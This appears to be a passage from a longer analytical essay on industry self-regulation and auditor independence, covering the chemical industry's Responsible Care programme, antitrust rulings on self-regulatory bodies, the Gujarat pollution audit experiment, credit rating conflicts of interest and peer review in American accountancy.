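In June 2002 the association approved a requirement for outside certification. It applied from 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. When Lenox criticised the programme in 2002, the industry's representative replied that it now had a modernised management system and a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since cited a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme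 to achieve its promise, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

Later studies do not show that certification achieved much. They compare changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same years and finds no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

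Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but what the auditors were certifying also matters. Firms could choose between the programme's own management system and a version combined with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Standards of this type require a firm to set goals, assign responsibility, measure progress and make corrections. A plant can do all of this and still emit a great deal. Outside auditors can make a body more likely to find violations of its rules and report them honestly, but high emissions are not a violation if the rules do not limit them.

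### Rules that suit the people who write them

Responsible Care favoured process over results from the start. Its pollution prevention code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Process rules are defensible, though, because chemical plants differ so much that a single limit might be trivial for one and impossible for another. A firm's engineers also usually know better than a committee where waste can be cut cheaply.

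Members can also agree to a numerical limit that most of them already meet. Suppose that ten firms emit between 10 and 100 tonnes for the same output, and six of them emit less than 60. Those six can vote for a limit of 60 without cutting their own emissions, then tell legislators that the industry has accepted a binding standard. If the body needs all ten firms to join, it may set the limit at 100, and no firm has to change anything. A rule that once required more than the law can also become redundant as the law catches up. Li and colleagues report that by 2002 the chemical association had recognised that this had happened to Responsible Care.

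Strict rules can also serve members' interests. If compliance staff and audits cost every firm $5m a year, they take 0.1 percent of revenue at a firm with $5bn in sales and 10 percent at a firm with $50m. The large firm may gladly pay that to keep small competitors out, so a demanding rule is not in itself evidence that its writers meant to serve the public. For example, a rule that requires expensive paperwork but sets no limit on emissions is too costly for a small rival and still too weak to protect the public.

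One solution is to give outsiders a vote, as the Forest Stewardship Council does. It divides votes among environmental, social and economic groups so that none can dominate. But firms that dislike rules written this way can write their own. The American forest industry's association set up a competing programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and for some time resisted the idea that its members needed outside auditors. Buyers who see both labels on timber may not know which one the timber companies control.

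### What competition law allows

American competition law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a company harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its loss. When a body run by competitors expels a company, or writes a standard that the company's product cannot meet, the result can look like a boycott. Lenox notes that fines are also likely to worry the competition authorities. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's weak control over its members to competition law.

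Antitrust law does not prohibit self-regulation. Robert Pitofsky, in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that self-regulation can let firms damage rivals "they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace". But he also argued that rigid or outdated readings of the law should not block well-intended programmes, and that clear, fair procedures help prevent abuse. Five Supreme Court decisions have settled much of what a self-regulatory body must do.

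Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, relied on private telephone lines to member firms of the New York Stock Exchange. The Exchange ordered those firms to cut the lines and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said this would have been an unlawful group boycott without the securities laws. Those laws gave the Exchange a duty to regulate its members, which might have justified the order, but they did not excuse issuing it without notice, an explanation or a chance to reply. A body with statutory duties should therefore state its charges and hear the other side before it excludes anyone. It also needs a written record, since a court may later ask for its reasons.

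A less powerful body has more freedom to expel members. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that expelled one of them without notice or a hearing. The shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court held that neither the expulsion nor the lack of a hearing was automatically illegal. A court can treat an expulsion as an automatically illegal boycott only if the plaintiff shows that the body has market power or controls something firms need in order to compete. Otherwise, the court weighs the expulsion's actual effects on competition.

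Because firms can leave, a credible self-regulatory body needs membership that they cannot easily do without. But the closer membership comes to being a condition of doing business, the more likely a court is to treat expulsion as an unlawful boycott. If membership hardly matters, expulsion is legally safe but unlikely to deter anyone.

The volunteers who write a body's rules can also expose it to liability. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society published a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, and Hydrolevel sold a rival device that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the relevant committee. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays. The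 chairman then prepared the society's reply, which cast doubt on the safety of time delays, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it against Hydrolevel. The Court held the society liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. A body therefore has a financial reason to keep volunteers away from questions that affect their employers, including routine requests to interpret a rule.

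Votes need similar protection. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was to vote on allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Companies may generally lobby a government for laws that hurt their competitors, and Allied Tube argued that it had the same freedom here because so many governments adopted the code. The Supreme Court disagreed. Allied Tube had technically followed the association's rules, which suggests that the rules were part of the problem. A body can limit how many votes one commercial interest may hold, or require separate approval from members who have no products to sell.

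Official status does not remove the risk that members will exclude competitors. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, a state agency. After dentists complained about competitors' low prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The FTC objected, and the board claimed the states' immunity from federal competition law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of particular decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not participate in the market. The ruling concerns state bodies, but like van Koten's experiments, it gives people designing self-regulatory bodies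 a reason to want a public agency that reads the files.

The risk of a lawsuit changes the board's calculation about whether to punish a member. Call the expected cost of a suit K. The board now has reason to expel only when

r × H > D + K

Suppose an expelled member has a 10 percent chance of winning a lawsuit and could prove a loss of $30m. The court would triple this to $90m, so K is $9m before legal fees. With H = $50m and D = $10m, as before, the chance of exposure at which punishing becomes worthwhile rises from 0.2 to 0.38. A private warning carries almost no risk of such a lawsuit, so cautious lawyers will tend to recommend one.

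A body can reduce K without becoming more lenient toward its members if it publishes its criteria in advance, gives the accused firm a hearing and excludes that firm's competitors from the panel. King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may also require "informed outsiders" to impose the sanctions. Outsiders gain no market share from an expulsion, which makes a boycott harder to allege, and they lose no dues if the member leaves. But outsiders who know enough are hard to find. King and Lenox could measure the chemical industry's performance only because federal law made its plants report their emissions, and they doubt that a study like theirs would be possible in many other industries.

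## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A self-regulatory body that needs informed outsiders can usually find them among professional auditors, who understand the business and don't compete in it. But the firm under inspection often chooses the auditor, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. This mainly lowers h, the chance that someone who has found a violation reports it honestly. It can also lower d, the chance of finding a violation, because an auditor who would rather not report a problem has little reason to look for one.

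### Why an auditor might soften a report

Suppose an auditor has found that a client broke a rule. With probability p, an honest report will cost the auditor the client's future business, which is worth B. With probability b, someone will uncover a false report, and the auditor will lose W, the value of its licence and good name. An auditor who weighs only these losses reports honestly when

b × W > p × B

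Suppose the client brings in $20,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five years, so B is $100,000. Suppose also that W is $1m and that an honest report has an even chance of driving the client away. The auditor will then report honestly if the risk of discovery is above 5 percent.

A client that pays the fee has some leverage even if it cannot dismiss the auditor, because it can dispute the bill or pay late. That leverage is greatest when the client supplies much of the auditor's income.

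A client's power to choose its auditor is probably more damaging than the payment, because the client can look for a lenient auditor before any audit begins. This practice, called auditor shopping, requires no bribe or threat and can work even if most auditors are honest. If nine out of ten auditors would report a violation, a firm with something to hide only needs to find the tenth. The honest nine lose that firm's business, and some may decide they have been too strict.

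Consulting raises B. If the client in the example also buys advice that earns the auditor $80,000 a year, five years' business is worth $500,000, and the risk of discovery has to exceed 25 percent. The client can also punish the auditor for a bad report by letting the consulting contract lapse, which few people notice, whereas dismissing the auditor would look suspicious. The auditors may also have to assess a system that their own colleagues designed.

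Individual auditors can have motives that their firm doesn't share and that rules about the firm's fees don't address. An auditor who hopes to work for the client some day has reason to be lenient, even if the firm would prefer a harsh report. The same hope could make the auditor stricter if the client likes to hire people who impressed it by finding problems.

Auditors who know a site well can become more lenient in their reports without intending to. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, argue that auditors who return to a site tend to look where they looked before and see things as its managers do. In the worst cases, managers who know an auditor well may feel able to offer a bribe.

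### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these conflicts comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a scheme introduced by the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. The plant hired an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

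An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) to carry out. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000. An auditor who took every required sample at a textile plant would therefore have lost about 16,000 rupees at the average price. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry had sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

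The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that met the study's criteria for these audits. Duflo and colleagues chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For the 233 plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of testing an average plant and left a small profit.
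- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen.

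The results for one pollutant, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, show how unreliable the ordinary audits were. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit, including 73 percent between 112.5 and 150 milligrams. The back-checks put only 19 percent of plants in that range and found 59 percent over the limit. So for every 59 plants that broke the limit, the auditors reported 7. Even if all 7 were real violators, h was no higher than 7/59, or about 12 percent. At that rate, the penalty would have to be more than eight times the gain from polluting to deter a plant, even if the auditors tested every plant and the regulator punished every violation they reported.

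The back-check readings did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' readings did, which they would have if plants had been aiming for that level to save money. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Many auditors seem to have written down a plausible number, which cost less than measuring.

The table extends the comparison to eight air and water pollutants. It shows the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, minus the share that back-checks found within it, in percentage points.

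| Pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 5 |
| Water | 27 | 11 |
| Air | 31 | −3 |

Overall, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. (The negative figure for air means that slightly fewer readings were compliant in the audits than in the back-checks.) Auditors still invented some readings. Under the new system, they placed 39 percent of soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for which plants filed, the overall improvement shrank from 23 percentage points to 19.

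Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. Changing the incentives was apparently enough to change how these firms reported, even without attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the plants' pollution. Plants under the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less than those under the old one. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which narrows to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

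The way the regulator punished violations probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found a plant emitting less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases. It did so in more than 70 percent of cases when emissions were above ten times the limit. Honest audits raised h for every plant, but only the worst polluters had much reason to fear the regulator's response.

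Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay mattered. But every plant under the new system got this change at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check. No evidence separates the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or the higher fee.

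The changes may well depend on one another. If the only change were a higher fee, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With back-checks alone, plants could still choose lenient auditors. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the tests.

### Factories that supply global brands

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that forbids such hazards.

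Short and colleagues studied audits that brands use to check whether their suppliers obey rules on child labour, pay, hours and safety. They obtained one large auditing company's records for 2004 to 2009, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so they could compare audits of the same factory, which controls for lasting differences between factories.

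Auditors listed 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. They listed 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, even after allowing for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Teams listed about 0.14 more violations for each extra training course their best-trained member had taken, or roughly one more for every seven courses. All-male teams listed about 6 or 7 percent fewer violations than teams that included women.

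These effects are much smaller than those in Gujarat, perhaps because the brands kept most of the control. They nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but cannot choose the auditor can rarely shop for a lenient one. The records also came from a single auditing company, so they do not cover what happens when a factory switches to a more lenient rival.

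Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors recorded. A longer list may contain more trivial complaints without being more accurate. But there is no obvious reason a factory would be safer when it pays for the audit itself, so the 8 percent gap probably reflects more lenient reporting.

### Bond ratings and the argument from reputation

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between the two dates as a natural test, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

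While only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which, according to Jiang and colleagues, cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

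The higher ratings may have been more accurate, because a borrower that pays an agency may also show it private information. Comparing two agencies' ratings cannot rule this out. But better information should lower some ratings, and it is not obvious why it would raise ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest. A paper in Review of Finance describes a similar pattern across types of security, in which agencies were most optimistic about the type that earned them the most revenue.

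Defenders of the system reply that an agency's whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth risking it. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of ratings between 1997 and 2007, sets out this argument but notes that several papers have found that who pays affects the level of ratings. In terms of the auditor's choice, the defenders are claiming that W is very large. It may be, but W consists largely of future profits, which competition can shrink. Competition also raises p, because an unhappy client can go elsewhere.

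*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened to ratings when a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less informative about bond yields. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

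Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about those industries could have produced the result. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth did not follow industry profits or the demand for debt. In industries where Fitch was strong, accounting figures still predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not simply become harder to foresee. The question is still open. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same episode with further controls for other factors that Fitch's share might have reflected, and it gave equal weight to the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations.

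The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Reputation works best when the people who buy a report want it to be accurate and soon find out if it wasn't. Bond ratings don't reliably meet either condition. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, and many buyers have reasons to prefer a generous rating. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends". For example, some pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds with good ratings,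 and investors who already own a bond lose money if an agency downgrades it.

Plants in Gujarat bought their own audit reports, and most wanted a pollution reading below the limit, so an auditor could benefit from a reputation for leniency. But Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, presumably because a clean plant gains from a report that the regulator believes. An industry with many clean firms might support a few strict auditors, but the firms that most need a strict audit would still avoid them.

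### Remedies and their costs

The simplest change is to make the client pay in advance. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required this. A client that has already paid cannot withhold the fee after seeing a bad result, but it can still hire a different firm next year.

Pooled fees go further by ending direct payment from the audited member to its auditor, but someone then has to set the fee. If it is too low, auditors skip tests, and if it is too high, the industry overpays for work that auditors may still do badly. If the members of a self-regulatory body manage the pool, they can keep every auditor's fee low without any one member having to threaten an auditor.

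Having the report's users pay the auditor can also create bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that ratings paid for by investors can lean towards the positions those investors hold, although scrutiny from a company's more sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Who owns the auditor can matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when they were issued by companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments. An industry that sets up its own audit company is likely to face suspicion that the company favours its owners.

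If someone other than the client assigns the auditor, shopping for a lenient one becomes much harder. But the assigner has to know which auditors are competent for which job, and each new auditor has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years where that learning takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. The assigner also has to be independent, since a committee of members could steer lenient auditors towards its friends. Random assignment from a list of qualified auditors prevents this, as long as the members do not control the list.

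India has since adopted random assignment in its national Environment Audit Rules of 2025, but the government will settle the assignment mechanism, the fees and the payment process later in guidelines, according to Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors grow lenient when their revenue depends on satisfied clients. The Gujarat results support that argument, but they cannot show how well random assignment would work without the other changes.

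Rotation limits familiarity between auditor and client, and it caps how many years of fees an auditor can lose by being honest. It does little to stop clients shopping for lenient auditors if they still choose the next one. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and most violations still went unreported. Rotation also loses what auditors have learned about a client. Managers at several audit firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back to a factory could make the audit faster and cheaper. An audit firm can instead rotate individual auditors among its clients, which costs less, but the firm still has the client's fees to lose. When Congress reformed American auditing in 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

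The law that Congress did pass, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. A ban on consulting lowers B but leaves the audit fee in place. In specialised fields, the people best able to judge a system may be the ones who advise on building it, and under a ban they may give up auditing if consulting pays better. A ban also needs a waiting period, because an audit firm can sell advice to a company one year and audit it the next. Auditors may also favour a client they hope to work for. A similar waiting period before they can take such a job addresses this, but it puts off some good recruits.

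Lawmakers can also make auditors liable to people who relied on a false report. This raises W, but only up to what the auditor and its insurers can pay. If a small audit firm has $2m in assets and insurance, it can lose no more in a lawsuit over a $500m disaster than in one over a $2m accident. Liability also makes audits more expensive and can lead auditors to refuse the riskiest clients, who most need checking. Other auditors may protect themselves with vague wording. A court also has to establish that the report was false when the auditor signed it, which is difficult if the evidence is gone or the standard was loose.

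Back-checks are the most direct way to raise b, because they catch false reports without waiting for a disaster. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive. The cost figure includes only part of what the plants spent on cleaning up, and the estimate of the harm from pollution may not fit the setting.

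A back-check is easiest when a second person can repeat the measurement, as when an engineer returns to a chimney ten days later and takes another sample. It is much harder to check in June whether managers took safety seriously in March, and two competent inspectors may honestly disagree about it. The back-checker also needs a reason to be honest. The colleges in Gujarat did not audit such plants themselves, so they had no clients among them to protect, but Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

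## Members inspecting each other: peer review in accountancy

From 1977 until Congress intervened in 2002, American accounting firms inspected one another, and a board that the firms paid for oversaw the results. The inspectors, unlike Gujarat's back-checkers, worked for audit firms. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, set up this system after bribery scandals and failed audits had led Congress to consider regulating auditors directly.

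### How the reviews worked

About 1,200 firms belonged to the AICPA section that ran the reviews, and together they audited some 17,000 companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Each firm had a review every three years. It could have the AICPA pick a team, use an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm of its choice. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined 1,001 reviews and found that firms had hired another firm in 914 of them. The AICPA did forbid two firms from reviewing each other.

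Reviewers checked whether the firm had a sound system of quality control and followed it, not whether its clients' accounts were right. That system had to cover independence from clients, staffing, the choice of clients, the conduct of audits and internal monitoring. Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files. Critics said a firm could hide poor work by tidying its files and coaching its staff. Reviewers also skipped audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, which probably included some of the worst.

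A reviewer who found no serious weaknesses gave an unmodified opinion, which could still list lesser ones. Serious weaknesses led to a modified opinion, and very serious ones to an adverse opinion. The AICPA kept these opinions in a public file, but the opinions did not name the clients whose audits had gone wrong. An expert panel thought the quality control standards were so general that firms with weak practices could pass. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, examined the panel's work in *The Accounting Profession* (2002).

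An AICPA committee then decided what the firm had to fix. In the year to June 2001 it ordered closer oversight of firms' internal monitoring 38 times, extra training 21 times and an early repeat review once. Expulsion was rare, but in December 2001 the section voted to expel a firm that had received an adverse opinion and had not taken the steps it agreed to. A second committee looked into lawsuits over failed audits. It did not meet the people who had done the audits, seldom read their files and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

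### A board on the firms' payroll

The Public Oversight Board monitored the peer reviews. Its five members came from business and public service and could appoint new members, but the firms' dues funded it. Its last chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at Arthur Andersen for ten years before running the General Accounting Office for 15. In the 2000–2001 round, not counting the largest firms, the board's staff visited 48 firms during their reviews, read the working papers for another 99, and read only the report and selected papers for 221 more.

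The firms used their control of the board's funding to resist a new kind of inspection. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked the board to check whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from clients. Weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of those rules, of varying seriousness. In May 2000 the AICPA section refused to pay for the board's checks. The five largest firms then agreed to more limited checks, but by January 2002 they had still not handed over documents the board had requested in July 2001.

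The firms protected themselves by withholding the money for a single inquiry. This was more targeted than resigning, and it let them keep all the benefits of membership.

The board's new charter, which took effect in February 2001, capped its budget at $5.2m a year. The GAO traced the idea to the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms, and reported that the SEC's chairman saw the cap as a way to get the firms to agree to any charter. The cap was more than 50 percent above the board's recurring spending, so it left enough for routine work. But an overseer has less room for unexpected work if those it oversees can limit its budget. The AICPA also rejected a proposal that reviewers should treat the board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client.

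### The review of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Deloitte examined 240 audits from the year to 31 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. In November, less than a week before Deloitte was to present its findings to Andersen's management, Enron announced it would restate its accounts for 1997 to 2000 and the first half of 2001.

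Deloitte extended its review to a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had audited Enron and which Deloitte had not originally selected. It also looked at how that office and three others had dealt with the kinds of transaction behind Enron's restatement. It did not examine the Enron audits themselves, because lawsuits had already put them off limits.

Enron, then the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Deloitte reported the results of its peer review to Andersen's management that month, and Andersen announced them at the start of January 2002. Deloitte's opinion was unmodified. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte did criticise the documentation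 of some audits, communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours watching the review and agreed with the opinion.

Deloitte's opinion may have been honest, since an unmodified opinion concerned the firm's system as a whole and gave no assurance about any single audit. But this defence of Deloitte is also a criticism of the peer review system. The rules kept reviewers away from the one audit that everyone wanted explained, so Andersen could pass its review even if that audit was disastrous.

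The Public Oversight Board voted on 20 January 2002 to dissolve itself, and it closed on 1 May. The board said it did so because it had not been consulted about plans for a new regulator, although the timing suggests that Enron was the cause. SEC chairman Harvey Pitt had proposed the regulator three days before the vote, after private talks with the AICPA and the largest firms. The board concluded that it would mislead the public if it went on appearing to oversee the profession. It also cited the refusal of funds in 2000, the stalled independence checks and the long fight over its charter. It acknowledged that many people had come to see peer review as "clubby" and not rigorous enough, but it still believed that the reviews had improved auditing.

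### Why a few large firms may go easy on one another

The ban on reciprocal reviews stopped two firms from trading favours directly, but it could not stop a general custom of leniency. Few other firms were large enough to review one of the five biggest, so each of the five could expect a competitor of similar size to review it within three years. In the round that included Andersen's review, for example, KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young.

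Suppose a harsh opinion on a rival would bring the reviewing firm $10m in new business, but might provoke a harsh opinion in return that would cost the reviewer $40m. The reviewer then does better by staying lenient if the chance of retaliation is above 25 percent, even if nobody makes a threat or a deal. That chance is close to zero among a thousand small firms, because the next reviewer probably knows nothing about the last review. It would be higher among five large accounting firms, or a handful of AI companies testing one another's models, because everyone would know who had been harsh to whom.

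The board's final report describes reviews of three of the five largest firms, PwC, Andersen and Ernst & Young, all of which received unmodified opinions. PwC's review took place in 2000, the same year the SEC disclosed the firm's 8,000 independence violations, and reviewers had to assess independence, among other things. The case does not prove leniency, because PwC may have repaired its controls by then and its reviewer did attach a letter of comments.

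Large firms could also be tough reviewers. Ernst & Young gave a modified opinion to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller national firm, because of weak checks at practices McGladrey had recently acquired. But McGladrey did not review Ernst & Young in that round, so Ernst & Young had less reason to fear retaliation.

### What the opinions told clients

Hilary and Lennox provide the best evidence in favour of peer review. They reasoned that if peer review opinions were worthless, companies would ignore them when choosing an auditor. For opinions issued between 1997 and 2003, they counted how many listed clients each audit firm gained and lost through dismissals over the following 12 months. They left out cases where the auditor had resigned, since a careful firm may resign to avoid a risky client.

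| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Three further results make it less likely that clients left bad firms because of what they already knew rather than because of the opinions. Opinions had no significant link with client gains and losses in the year before they were released. Clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, but not to those they could have noticed. Firms with bad opinions also failed to win new clients, who would have known less about them beforehand than existing clients did.

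Firms whose peer reviews reported no weaknesses were also less likely to have clients whose accounts had led to SEC enforcement action. This is weaker evidence of the reviews' accuracy than it looks, because the SEC may have used the review opinions to decide which audits to investigate.

Reviewers can give clients useful information and still be too lenient. If every reviewer reported only half of a firm's faults, clients could still tell the better firms from the worse ones, but h, the chance of honest reporting, would be 0.5. Reviewers gave modified or adverse opinions to just 4 percent of firms, and Hilary and Lennox accept that the reviewers may have missed serious problems.

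Their sample also provides little evidence about the largest firms. The median firm had 25 staff and one listed client. The sample included only seven national firms, and Andersen was not among them because its review had overlapped with the Enron scandal. The results barely changed when Hilary and Lennox removed the national firms, so the findings mostly describe small firms that had little chance to develop a custom of mutual leniency.

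Reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with, meaning that both firms were national or their offices were close together. This seems more likely to be because non-competitors overlooked real faults than because competitors exaggerated them. Firms could dispute a review in a letter to the AICPA, but Hilary and Lennox read all of these letters and found no firm that had done so. Teams that the AICPA had picked were harsher too, though they carried out only 14 of the reviews.

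Firms that reviewed others received milder opinions themselves. These firms were probably better to begin with, because a firm needed a good report of its own before it could review anyone, but the pattern could also reflect an exchange of favours.

### Full-time inspectors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It is a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget, according to TechTarget's *PCAOB (Public Company Accounting Oversight Board)*. An auditor must register with the PCAOB to work for a listed company, so, like a broker in FINRA, it cannot easily resign to escape a penalty. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, so audit firms cannot withhold it.

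The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, who make annual visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit other firms at least once every three years. They examine about 50 to 55 audits at each of the largest firms, according to a PCAOB board member's speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. They choose audits mainly by risk, but can also consider a company's size and pick some at random.

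The Act's section on inspections, OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, allows the PCAOB to inspect audits that are in litigation, so a lawsuit would no longer prevent the inspection of an audit like Enron's. It also requires the PCAOB to report violations to the SEC and state regulators where appropriate, and to investigate or discipline the firm. A commissioner's speech, SEC's *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers*, quotes a description of the PCAOB as able to "regulate every detail of an accounting firm's practice".

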